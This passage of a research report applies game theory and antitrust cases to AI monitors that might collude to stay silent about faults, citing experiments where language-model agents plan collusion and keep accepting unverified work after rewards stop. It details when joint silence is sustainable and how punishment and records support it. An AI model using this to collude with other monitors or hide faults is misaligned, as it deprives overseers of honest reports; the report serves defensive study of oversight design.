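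Instructions or training could also give a model a discount factor unrelated to the length of its context. Keppo and colleagues' sellers priced differently when their prompts gave different discount factors, even though their actual future was the same. If training rewarded a monitor for its total score over hundreds of batches, the monitor could learn to protect later rewards and keep doing so when it has only a few batches left.

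The company could easily test these possibilities by giving the same monitors contexts of one, five and fifty batches, with the same instructions and faults, and comparing how many faults they report. If they report equally few in all three, shorter contexts will not help, and the company should look for a different remedy. It should compare the same number of batches early in each context, since a long context may also make a model less accurate and cause it to miss more faults.

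A monitor that knows its context will end after exactly ten batches knows which round is its last. If the context may instead end after any batch, and lasts ten on average, the monitor has a discount factor of 0.9 and never knows that a round is its last. The fixed length is better at preventing collusion in theory, but it depends on the monitors reasoning backwards from the last round. Short contexts are safer than either because they don't depend on this reasoning.

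### Who can see whose verdicts

The arrangements so far mostly give all monitors the same view of one another, but a company could instead let each monitor see the verdicts of only some of the others. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players on a network who can observe and message only their neighbours. The folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one player leaves all the others connected.

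A line of eight monitors, each of which sees only the monitors next to it, is not 2-connected, because removing one from the middle splits the line in two. Joining the two ends makes a ring, which is 2-connected. A star, in which every other monitor sees only the central one, is not 2-connected, because removing the central monitor disconnects all the others.

Two routes matter because players may lie. To punish a deviator, distant players must learn who it is, and whoever passes the message on might change it or accuse an innocent player. In a 2-connected network, any two players are on a common loop, so news can travel both ways round and a single liar can interfere in only one direction. Benso's protocol attaches to every message a random number that only the sender's neighbours see. If a player lies, its neighbours send that number round the other way. A distant player that receives the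 matching number knows not to believe the message.

With Benso's protocol, if the longest loop has m players, every monitor knows about a deviation after at most 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds, and punishment starts in the next round. For a ring of four, this makes k = 7 in the earlier calculation, so the monitors would need a discount factor of 0.96 rather than 0.75 to sustain silence. For a ring of eight, k is 67 and they would need 0.998. These figures assume that monitors send one message per batch, and another protocol may be faster. Monitors that could exchange many messages between batches would need far less patience.

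Monitors connected in a line or a star may still be able to sustain joint silence. Without 2-connection the folk theorem fails only for some payoffs, and the punishment for breaking joint silence is unusually simple. Each monitor punishes by reporting honestly, so the monitors do not need to know who reported first. If the monitor at one end of a line reports a fault, its neighbour sees this and does best to start reporting too, which ends the first monitor's bounties for lone reports. The remaining monitors follow one after another. This requires no messages that a monitor could falsify. Any link between two monitors can therefore help to sustain silence.

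Benso's theorem matters more for agreements to punish an individual monitor, for example by disputing every flag a deserter raises. Colluders then need reliable information about who deserted. Connecting the monitors in a line or a star makes that information less reliable, although Benso considers only one deviator at a time and leaves group deviations as an open problem.

The best network for the company has no links between monitors, and each monitor sends its verdicts only to the principal. Where monitors have to build on one another's work, the company could pass on the evidence without saying which monitor found it or whether the others agreed. At the other extreme, three coding agents that review one another's work form a triangle, which is 2-connected, and each sees directly how the other two have treated it.

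## Practices that make collusion easier, and their counterparts in AI oversight

A company may let its monitors see one another's work to avoid duplicate reports, but this can also help them collude. Many ordinary business practices likewise help firms collude, and antitrust lawyers call them facilitating practices. The OECD's *Roundtable on Facilitating Practices in Oligopolies* (2008) places them between a cartel agreement and firms merely taking each other's behaviour into account. The most common is exchanging information. The company writes the rules its monitors work under, so it can change any rule that helps them collude.

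### Three ways to help

In *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, Salop (1982) explains the difficulties of collusion using an example of two firms that each choose a high or a low price. Each firm earns 100 if both choose the high price and 70 if both choose the low price. If only one firm chooses the low price, it earns 140 and its rival loses 10.

Suppose both firms start at the low price. Whichever raises its price first loses 10 until the other follows, and the other has a reason to delay because it earns 140 in the meantime. Advance notice solves this problem, because a firm can announce an increase and go ahead only if its rival announces one too. Once both charge the high price, each can earn 140 by cutting its price, but only until the other notices, so practices that speed up detection also make collusion easier.

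Firms can also change the payoffs directly. In Salop's example, each firm promises to pay an outsider 50 if it charges the low price while its rival charges the high one. A lone price cut then earns 90, less than the 100 from charging the high price, so neither firm would cut its price even for one round. The penalty also makes the high price easier to reach, because when one firm raises its price, the other now earns more by following than by keeping its own price low.

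A practice can therefore help firms reach an agreement, help them check on one another, or make cheating less profitable. According to the OECD, the EU's merger guidelines use similar headings: reaching terms, monitoring deviations and deterrence. For monitors, a penalty for defecting works like a smaller bounty. The formula for δ* leaves out help with reaching agreement, but that help may matter most, since chat let groups of eight people collude when the formula predicted they could not.

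### Cases from antitrust

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. It hoped to increase competition, but it accidentally helped the firms check on one another. Within a year, average prices for those grades rose by 15–20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, who studied the episode in 1997, found that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise, and concluded that publication had weakened competition. Stigler's theory of secret discounts predicts this result, though this is only a single episode.

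Governments create a similar problem when they buy things. The OECD's *Fighting Cartels in Public Procurement* (2008) warns that publishing who bid and on what terms helps competitors coordinate better in later tenders and lets them detect and punish a firm that broke a collusive agreement.

Announcements can help firms agree. Carlton, Gertner and Rosenfield (1997), in *Communication Among Competitors*, point out that information a firm releases to customers and investors may also reach its competitors, intentionally or not. In 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the company they all used to publish fares. An airline could post a higher fare weeks before it took effect, see whether the others matched it, and withdraw or change it before selling any tickets at that price. The department estimated that the practice had cost passengers up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and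 1992. The airlines settled and agreed to stop most such advance announcements.

Container shipping lines announced intended price increases several weeks ahead without being bound by them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recounts how the European Commission responded in 2016 by changing what the lines could publish instead of fining them. Fourteen lines promised that for three years they would announce prices no more than 31 days before they took effect, and would treat any announced price as a binding maximum. The lines could still inform their customers of upcoming prices.

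When one channel is closed, colluders may switch to another. Chassang and Ortner describe a trend of firms signaling collusive plans to competitors during earnings calls, in which executives answer investors' questions. This is hard to forbid because investors have a legitimate interest in a firm's strategy.

Contracts with customers can reduce the payoff to cheating. Buyers of large turbine generators ordered them long before delivery, and some contracts promised a rebate if the seller later offered anyone else a lower price. If a seller with ten outstanding orders cut its price by $1 million for a new customer, it would owe $10 million in rebates. The Justice Department alleged that these clauses helped General Electric and Westinghouse coordinate. Salop explains that buyers accept them because each buyer values its own protection, while the cost of higher prices falls on all buyers. In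 one of his examples, a clause adopted by only one firm raises that firm's profit from 70 to 80 and its rival's from 70 to 130.

Salop also counts promises to match a rival's price among these practices. Customers who want the lower price will tell the firm about the rival's discount, which the firm has already committed to match. In Salop's first example, the price cutter's payoff would fall from 140 to 70 almost immediately. The promise can therefore leave firms with no reason to cut prices, even though it looks like fierce competition.

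### Intermediaries who recommend bids

Some cartels have an outsider coordinate them. In the Japanese town of Kumatori, a trade association privately told construction firms what to bid for public contracts. A ring of stamp dealers paid a New York taxi driver to collect their bids, at $30 an hour plus $50 per auction from each participant.

Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Mediated Collusion*, work out when such an intermediary is useful. Firms bid for a contract that costs them nothing to fulfil and for which the buyer will pay at most 1. The lowest bid wins. The cartel can penalise a firm that disobeys, but only up to a limit, for example by going back to competitive bidding in future auctions. With two firms and a maximum penalty of 0.35, the cartel's expected profit depends on what the buyer discloses after the auction:

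| What the buyer discloses | Profit without an intermediary | Profit with one |
|---|---|---|
| Only who won | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Who won and the winning bid | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All bids | 0.70 | About 0.93 |

If the buyer discloses only who won, the firms can agree in advance on a winner. The other firm could take the contract by bidding slightly less and accepting the penalty, so the price cannot exceed 0.35. If the buyer also discloses the winning bid, both firms can bid the same amount and each win half the time. A firm that undercuts then gains only the other half of the price and pays the penalty, so the price can rise to 0.70.

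Also disclosing the losing bid makes collusion easier only if the firms have an intermediary. The intermediary varies its recommendations and gives them privately, so a firm does not know how low it would have to bid to win. Because all the bids become public, the intermediary also catches a firm that ignored its recommendation and still lost. In this model, Stigler's view that publicly opened bids are ideal for detecting price cuts holds only for cartels with an intermediary.

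Adding bidders does not solve the problem. If the maximum penalty stays at 0.35, profit in a very large group approaches 0.72 with an intermediary, about twice what the group could earn with a common price. The model assumes the firms know one another's costs and the intermediary can commit to a plan. Ortner and colleagues suspect that current pricing algorithms do not randomise in this way, but note that shared pricing software could.

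In AI oversight, an orchestrator, which distributes work to other agents and collects their results, is the closest thing to an intermediary. Suppose four monitors have S = B = 4, and in a quarter of all rounds an orchestrator secretly tells one of them, chosen at random, to report. A monitor told to stay silent then has a one in five chance that a colleague is about to report, in which case its own report would earn no bounty. Leaving out any penalty for missing a fault that a colleague reports, the critical discount factor falls from 0.75 to 0.71 if the orchestrator sees every verdict. If the orchestrator learns only whether the batch merged, it cannot catch a monitor that reports alongside the chosen one, and the critical discount factor stays at 0.75. The effect is modest, and the company still learns of a quarter of the faults, but this is a reason to keep individual verdicts from the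 orchestrator.

### Counterparts in AI oversight

The table matches these practices to features that a company might build into its oversight.

| Feature | Counterpart among firms | What it helps with | Change that removes it | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors see one another's verdicts | Published concrete prices and bids | Checking | Send verdicts only to the principal | None for this change; analogy and theory |
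| Shared memory of reasons | Information exchange | Agreeing and checking | Separate memories; share evidence without conclusions | None; analogy |
| Points for agreeing with the majority | Rebate clauses | Makes reporting alone pay less | Score verdicts against independently established facts | None; analogy and calculation |
| Announced draft verdicts | Advance fare announcements; price matching | Agreeing; makes reporting alone pay less | Sealed verdicts that are final | None; analogy |
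| One orchestrating agent | Intermediary who recommends bids | Agreeing and checking | Use a fixed program to distribute work; verdicts bypass it | Indirect, from agents that were not monitors |
| Free-text channels | Cartel meetings | Agreeing | No channel, or a few fixed message types | Tested, on agents that were not monitors |

Points for agreement may look like a cheap way to discourage careless verdicts. Suppose each monitor gets g extra points whenever it agrees with the majority. All the monitors earn these points when they all report and also when they all stay silent, but a monitor that reports alone gives them up. The bounty is then effectively B − g, and the threshold becomes

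δ* = 1 − S/(n(B − g)).

For four monitors with S = B = 4, awarding two points for agreement lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.50. Awarding three points lowers it to zero, so the monitors would stay silent even if they never met again. The same points also stabilise honest reporting, because a monitor that stays silent while the others report loses g. They reinforce whatever the group is already doing, so they are especially harmful once it has begun to collude.

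Draft verdicts help monitors collude in two ways. A monitor can try staying silent without risk, like an airline testing a higher fare, by posting "no fault" as a draft and changing it if another monitor reports a fault. Monitors that see a draft report can also add their own before the deadline. No monitor could then earn the bounty for being the only one to report, just as price matching leaves a price cutter with no advantage. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests having agents act without seeing one another's current actions, as in a sealed-bid auction. For monitors, this means submitting final verdicts before seeing any others.

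Shared memory can spread a lenient standard without any monitor proposing it. If one monitor writes that missing access logs are acceptable in internal tools, the next may treat this as settled policy. The same source suggests giving agents different, partly overlapping information, so that they cannot easily tell whether another agent broke an arrangement or saw different information. This suits market agents better than monitors, because fewer monitors would read each line of code. Giving every monitor the whole batch but its own private memory avoids this problem.

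### What agents do with a private channel

The most direct evidence on communication comes from *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which studied teams of agents dividing up software tasks. The agents discussed the tasks in a shared channel, and then each claimed one or skipped its turn. Each agent had its own skills and costs, and all had instructions to maximise the team's total score.

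The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the shared one. They did not hint that the pair should collude, and they presented both channels the same way. For comparison, they ran the same tasks without a private channel. They used 19 models and ten random set-ups for each.

"Coalition advantage" measured how much closer the pair came than the rest of the team to the best results available to them. A language model also read the messages and rated how collusive they were on a scale from 0 to 5.

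| Effect of adding the private channel | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion score for the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

The messages became more collusive, but the agents' choices did not reliably change. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for cases where agents plan to collude and then often choose something else.

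Even the change in the messages may overstate the problem. In one message that the researchers cite as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. On the simplest scale, a score of 2 means coordination that "could be normal cooperation". The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

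Talk between agents can still be harmful. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage, compared with 11 without that instruction. Some agents seem to have failed to collude because of incompetence rather than restraint. Agents built on Kimi-K2-Instruct were told to collude but left better tasks unclaimed even when they could choose first. More capable agents might carry out their plans. The researchers also reran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 set-ups, and the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This result is only suggestive, because they picked the model for its already high advantage in the main experiment.

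These agents chose once and earned no bounty for exposing a partner. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about whether a channel helps agents agree, but it didn't test whether they would keep to an agreement when reporting earned them a higher reward.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a remedy. In 40 pairs of runs, two GPT-5.4-mini agents were told to collude. In one run of each pair, another copy of the model acted as an auditor, reading their private channel and posting any coordination it found on the shared board. This reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, although the interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.71 to 6.06. The auditor was told to flag any private deal about tasks, harmful or not, so the test does not show that it could tell collusion from ordinary teamwork. A principal might not need an auditor that can, since the principal could forbid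 monitors to discuss verdicts in private. Each run was also a single short task, which gave the colluders little chance to learn to disguise their messages.

Another experiment relevant to orchestrators simulated a hospital system in which one agent controlled supplies that all the departments needed. The researchers told groups of agents to favour themselves covertly, and measured how far each group fell short of its best available result on a normalised scale. Groups that included the supply agent fell short by 0.02–0.08, compared with 0.20–0.32 for groups without it. This suggests that a company should watch its most powerful agents most closely, but it does not test the theory of intermediaries, because the supply agent controlled resources and did not recommend verdicts.

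### What the company would give up

Most facilitating practices also have benefits. The OECD roundtable credits information exchange with better forecasts, useful comparisons between firms and more efficient production, and concludes that authorities usually have to examine each practice in context. Similarly, a shared memory could save monitors from repeatedly investigating the same false alarm, and one monitor might explain a fault that another had misunderstood. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a summary of a workshop on collusion between AI systems, names private channels and lasting identities as features that affect how easily agents collude, but warns that preventing collusion could disrupt desirable cooperation.

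To measure how much accuracy it would lose without discussion, a company can run the same batches, with known faults, both with and without it. The company may not have to choose between discussion and secrecy, because the monitors could submit sealed verdicts and a separate group that never works with them could then discuss the evidence and give a second opinion. This costs more, because both groups have to read the code, but the original monitors would not learn from the discussion who had reported.

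The second group should receive the evidence itself, not just a colleague's summary. In another of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, colluding agents spread a false claim about when another agent was available, and the others accepted it in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers showed all the agents a reliable record of that agent's availability, none accepted the claim, although the colluders kept making it about as often.

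None of these changes requires the principal to see less. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* recommends logging all messages between agents, their actions, and everything they read from or write to memory. The principal needs those records to investigate a suspicious run of silence and to judge whether a flag was correct. It has to store them where the monitors cannot read them, which can be hard. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, found one another through traces in a software repository that OpenAI had not intended as a communication channel.

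Outsiders may want to see the records too. Public buyers publish bids partly to stop officials from abusing their discretion, and an AI company might similarly publish its monitors' verdicts to show that its oversight works. But a monitor that can search the web could read those verdicts. The company could instead give auditors private access to the full records and publish only totals, after a delay.

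The same paper warns that restricting communication may also make it harder for agents to report collusion they are taking part in. Each monitor therefore needs a direct channel to the principal that the other monitors and the orchestrator cannot see.

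## Rotation, replacement and memory

Colluding monitors protect their arrangement because they expect to keep working together. A company can weaken that expectation by moving monitors between groups, replacing them or erasing their memory. These steps are easier with software than with staff, but an AI monitor's replacement may be a copy of the same model, with the same habits and access to the same notes.

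### How often to rotate

Shuffling monitors lowers their effective discount factor from δ to δ(1 − q), where q is the probability that a group breaks up after each round. Joint silence then pays only if

δ(1 − q) ≥ δ*.

Rotation therefore prevents joint silence if q is above 1 − δ*/δ. With S = B = 4 and δ = 0.95, this threshold is 0.47 for two monitors, 0.21 for four and 0.08 for eight. The company would have to break up a pair about every second round, but it could leave a group of eight together for an average of 12 rounds.

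Rotation also works on very patient monitors, whereas delaying reports works poorly on them. At δ = 0.99, the company would have to delay four monitors' information about one another by 29 rounds, but the q it needs for rotation rises only from 0.21 to 0.24.

These figures hold even if the monitors stop reporting again in their next groups, as long as their new colleagues treat every arrival alike. A monitor's prospects after a move are then the same whether or not it reported before, so they don't affect its decision to report. Rotation protects the company because any punishment for reporting ends when the monitor moves.

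If the new colleagues know what the monitor did, the punishment can continue. Suppose new groups fall silent at once unless they recognise a deserter among them, which they do with probability φ. The effective discount factor becomes δ(1 − q(1 − φ)), where q is the chance of a reshuffle after each round. With δ = 0.95 and q = 0.3, four monitors can sustain silence if new colleagues recognise a deserter about 30% of the time. Even if the company reshuffles after every round, 79% is enough.

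A company might prefer to replace monitors one at a time, so that somebody in the group always knows the code. If each newcomer ends the joint silence for good, the silence lasts only until the first replacement. If newcomers join in and help punish deserters, only the chance of its own replacement weakens a monitor's incentive to stay silent. The table shows how likely each monitor's replacement must be in every round to prevent joint silence, again with δ = 0.95.

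| Monitors | If every newcomer ends the silence | If newcomers join the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 47% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 21% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 7.9% |

A company with eight monitors could keep each for almost 100 rounds in the first case, but only about 12 in the second.

### Punishment by strangers

Rotation can fail to prevent collusion even if monitors know nothing about their new colleagues. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation when its members keep changing partners and know only what has happened to them. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone. A single defection therefore spreads through the community and eventually affects the player who started it.

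The same could happen in a pool of monitors that the company pairs at random for each batch, without telling them who their partners are. With S = B = 4, a monitor gets 2 points for staying silent with its partner and 4 for reporting alone. If each monitor can see whether its current partner reported, contagion can sustain silence when the discount factor δ is at least 0.69 in a pool of four, 0.74 in a pool of six and 0.77 in a pool of eight. A fixed pair needs 0.50, so random pairing makes silence harder to sustain, but far less than the rotation formula implies. In a pool of four, a monitor has a one-in-three chance of keeping the same partner for the next batch, so the formula would cut a δ of 0.95 to 0.32 and rule out joint silence.

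*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains a weakness of contagion. A player who meets a defector early on will think that hardly anyone else is infected, and may prefer to keep cooperating because defecting would spread the infection and reduce its own future payoffs. Kandori's solution requires that a player lose a great deal by cooperating with a defector, and in a large community the required loss becomes implausibly large. Under contagion, a single mistake also ends cooperation permanently.

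Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved both problems by making the punishment milder. After each round everyone sees the same random number, and for some numbers, all the players go back to cooperating. An infected player then has less to lose by spreading the infection, so it is willing to punish. Ellison also showed that the players can do without the random number by splitting the rounds into, say, three separate games, so that a defection in round 1 affects only rounds 4, 7, 10 and so on. This makes very patient players act as if they were less patient, which softens the punishment.

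Contagion does not work in every game. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, point out that in the prisoner's dilemma a player who punishes at least gains something in the current round. In other games punishing can hurt the punisher both now and later, and simple contagion fails. Monitors of a shared stream of code are like players in the prisoner's dilemma, because a monitor that reports gains in the current round whenever the bounty is larger than its share of the side gain. By contrast, agents that earn points for judging each other's work correctly lose points when they reject correct work as a punishment.

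The monitors punish each other by reporting honestly, so once one had reported, rotation would also help to spread honesty through the pool. The company could start this with a monitor that reports every fault, whatever the others do. Ellison conceded that one "crazy" player who always defects would be enough to undo this kind of cooperation. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves more generally that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma almost disappears in a large anonymous population where each player has some fixed chance of being such a defector, however patient the others are. The theorem is about very large populations, so a company could not use it to work out how many monitors that report every fault a pool of eight would need.

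### Records do the work of memory

Collusion becomes easier if monitors can look up their new colleagues. Kandori also proved that a community of strangers can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically.

*Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that records can support cooperation in a population whose members are constantly replaced if they include both what a player did and what its partners did to it, provided that players last a long time and the records contain few errors. Others can then tell whether a player defected unprovoked or was punishing a defector. A record of only the player's own actions is much less useful, because both cases appear as defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a record can support cooperation only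 if a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, and sometimes not even then.

A dashboard showing how many faults each monitor has reported resembles the weaker record. A log of each monitor's verdict on every batch resembles the stronger one, and it would let rotated monitors recognise deserters almost as well as if they had never moved. A company that rotates its monitors should therefore be especially careful to keep this log from them.

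### Rotation among people

The best-known experiment on rotation concerns bribery, which is closer to collusion between a monitor and the agent it reviews than to joint silence among monitors. In 1998, the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff regularly in sensitive posts. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999) tested whether this was likely to work. It was published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

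Each round paired a "firm" with an "official", and went as follows:

1. The firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers.
2. If the official accepted, the official received three times the amount. There was then a 0.3% chance that both players would be thrown out and lose everything they had earned.
3. The official chose an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, or a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A manipulated decision also cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers.

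The participants, mostly students in Bonn, played 30 rounds under instructions that did not mention bribery. In the rotation sessions, 54 people were randomly paired each round. Abbink compared them with 18 pairs who had stayed together in an earlier experiment.

| | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Manipulated decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
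| Average earnings per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

Rotation cut manipulated decisions by two thirds. Firms offered less, and officials were less likely to return the favour after taking a bribe. Some officials evidently still returned favours even though they gained nothing by it, since the bribe was already paid and the firm could not identify them later. Rotation may be more effective than these sessions suggest, because each firm was switching among only three officials, although nobody told the participants this.

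In later experiments, too, rotation mainly changed what officials did. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours to strangers less often. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer bribes.

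There is less evidence on whether to replace people one at a time or all together. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argued that an organisation that outlives its members can get them to cooperate more than they otherwise would. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved a folk theorem for such organisations, which requires that members stay for a long time and overlap for long enough. This suggests that a company should replace the whole group at once. But *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared the two methods with people in pairs and found at best weak support for the idea that overlap helps cooperation. Newcomers responded to what had happened before they arrived, though too little to make much difference.

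Rotation also has drawbacks that Abbink's experiment leaves out. Officials have to learn each new job, and an administration that rotates them needs people with broader training, who may expect higher salaries. An AI monitor can start at once but still has to learn about the code. If it must read 200,000 tokens of background and each batch is 10,000 tokens long, using a fresh monitor for every batch means reading 21 times as much text as the batches contain. Replacing the monitor every 12 batches reduces this to less than three times. A fresh monitor may also miss a fault whose parts arrived in separate batches.

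### Replacing language models that already collude

Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* tests replacement directly on language models. It uses Shi and colleagues' game, in which two agents earn points for accepting each other's work although their instructions effectively require them to reject it. Cahyono saved the history of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, when both agents had accepted in the same episode for the second time. He then continued each history in many different ways, for example by stopping the reward or replacing one agent with a fresh one, so that each pair could be compared with itself. The study had 1,325 runs, most of them three to five episodes long.

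The table gives the share of episodes after the change in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty of 10 points for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
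| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Once the pairs had started colluding, two of the three models went on much as before, even when every episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn", and then accepted. The third model, GPT-6-Luna, colluded less after the notice, but only in 8 of its 15 histories.

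The penalty should have been large enough to change the agents' decisions. If the partner's work is correct 90% of the time, accepting it now loses an average of 1 point, while rejecting it earns 1. The agents had only four episodes to learn this, and without the message they got no explanation for their lower reward. The message had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other two.

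Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding while the reward was off, because the newcomer rejected everything. But the agent that stayed still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner did not change their rate. The remaining colluder matters less if one report is enough to stop a batch, because an honest newcomer then protects the company even when its colleague accepts everything. It matters more if agents review each other's work, because nobody else checks what it accepts.

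While the reward continued, the newcomers soon learned to accept too. When one colluder remained, GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All the DeepSeek pairs resumed colluding in both cases.

Replacing one colluder with a newcomer built on a different model did not reliably stop collusion, which returned in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new and came from the same two models, collusion arose in 38 of 90 runs. The result also depended on which model the newcomer used. Next to a Gemini colluder, collusion returned in all 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer but in only 7 of 15 with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer. This difference roughly matches how readily each model colludes from a fresh start, which a company could measure before choosing a replacement.

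### Where the agents kept the habit

Wiping both memories ended collusion in every pair, so Cahyono tried removing only parts of them after the reward had stopped.

| Part removed from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for past verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |

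No single part of the memory sustained the collusion in all three models, and DeepSeek could apparently reconstruct it from whatever was left. Without their old messages, Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still colluded in 96% of episodes, compared with 22% for the other Gemini pairs. The pairs with an agreement may have repeated it elsewhere in their memory. A company that deletes the monitors' chat but keeps their notes could therefore leave the collusion intact.

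Old memories mattered more than recent ones in a small test on five GPT-6-Luna pairs. Agents that could remember only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five episodes after the reward stopped, and in none of the next five, when they could no longer remember any rewarded episodes. Pairs with full memories colluded in 72% of episodes in both periods.

The agents may have just been repeating themselves. Cahyono tested this with pairs that had not yet colluded and had mostly rejected each other's work, changing the rule so that they could accept work based on a summary. Almost all of them dropped the habit of rejecting and accepted immediately, whereas pairs that had learned to accept usually did not go back to rejecting.

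Repairing the rule worked better than replacing any agent, and it didn't require anyone to detect the collusion first. Once colluding pairs could send complete logs, they rejected faulty work almost as reliably as pairs with wiped memories, which accepted none.

### How the formula fares

The formula explains how the collusion started better than why it continued. It predicts no collusion without a reward, because there is then no side gain, and pairs that never had a reward never colluded. It also predicts that collusion should end immediately when the reward stops, since δ* rises to 1 when S is zero, but stopping the reward had almost no effect in two of the models. Nor does the formula explain why an agent would keep accepting alongside a newcomer that rejects everything.

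However, these agents could never gain by defecting, so the experiment cannot show whether rotation breaks up collusion that depends on threats. Pricing programs trained by Q-learning behave more as the formula predicts. Cahyono cites work showing that they stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. Cahyono's pilot with language models in a pricing game could not show whether language models also stop. New sellers did not start at competitive prices, so prices that stayed high after a change of rival might have reflected only inertia.

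The results also come from a single game with a rule that nobody could follow, and from pairs that had colluded within their first ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start colluding, or that were doing other work, might stop more easily. Five GPT-6-Luna pairs working on database questions colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had stopped.

### What counts as a new monitor

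When an official moves to another post, the replacement is clearly someone else, but it is less clear whether a replacement AI monitor is different from the one before it. A collusive habit could be stored in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in its context, or in records outside the model, such as shared notes and logs of past verdicts. Replacing a monitor can change any of these and leave the others unchanged.

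In Cahyono's experiment, the habit of colluding was in the context. A fresh copy with the same weights rejected unverified work from the start. Bringing in a different model did not prevent collusion from returning while the reward and one experienced colluder remained. For collusion that develops on the job, a company should therefore clear the whole group's context before it pays for a different model.

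If a model learned during training to stay silent, every copy has the habit, and a fresh context does not remove it. Copies may also coordinate without contact. Cahyono cites a study in which models that could not communicate were more likely to settle on the same choice if they came from the same family. Retraining might remove a learned habit of silence, and a monitor from another developer might not have it.

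Economists have studied similar situations in families and organisations. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) models members who share their predecessors' preferences but did not witness anything that happened before they arrived. In *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006), short-lived players have the preferences of a single player who lives forever. A monitor that cares about the rewards of later copies would be like a member of such a dynasty. Replacing it would not make it less patient, but its successor could punish a deserter only if it learned of the desertion.

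Records matter in every case because a replacement that reads its predecessor's notes may take over its biases against particular agents and its standard of evidence, as well as its information about the code. The company could instead write the background material itself or have an agent outside the group write it. The material would include facts about the code but leave out past verdicts and the reasons for them.

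To find out what it needs to change, a company can give the same batches, with faults it already knows about, to four versions of a monitor:

- the current one, with its context and notes
- a fresh copy with the notes
- a fresh copy without them
- a different model without them

If only the current monitor stays silent, clearing the context is enough. If the fresh copy with notes is silent too, the habit probably comes from the notes. If only the different model reports the faults, the cause is probably in the weights, although the other model may just be better at finding faults. The company should run each version for several rounds under its usual rewards, because Cahyono's newcomers all rejected unverified work at first and many of them learned to accept it within five episodes.

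## Asymmetry between monitors

Monitors may find it harder to collude if they differ in their payoffs, their abilities, what they know, or the model they run on. Some of these differences disrupt joint silence much more than others.

### Unequal bounties and abilities

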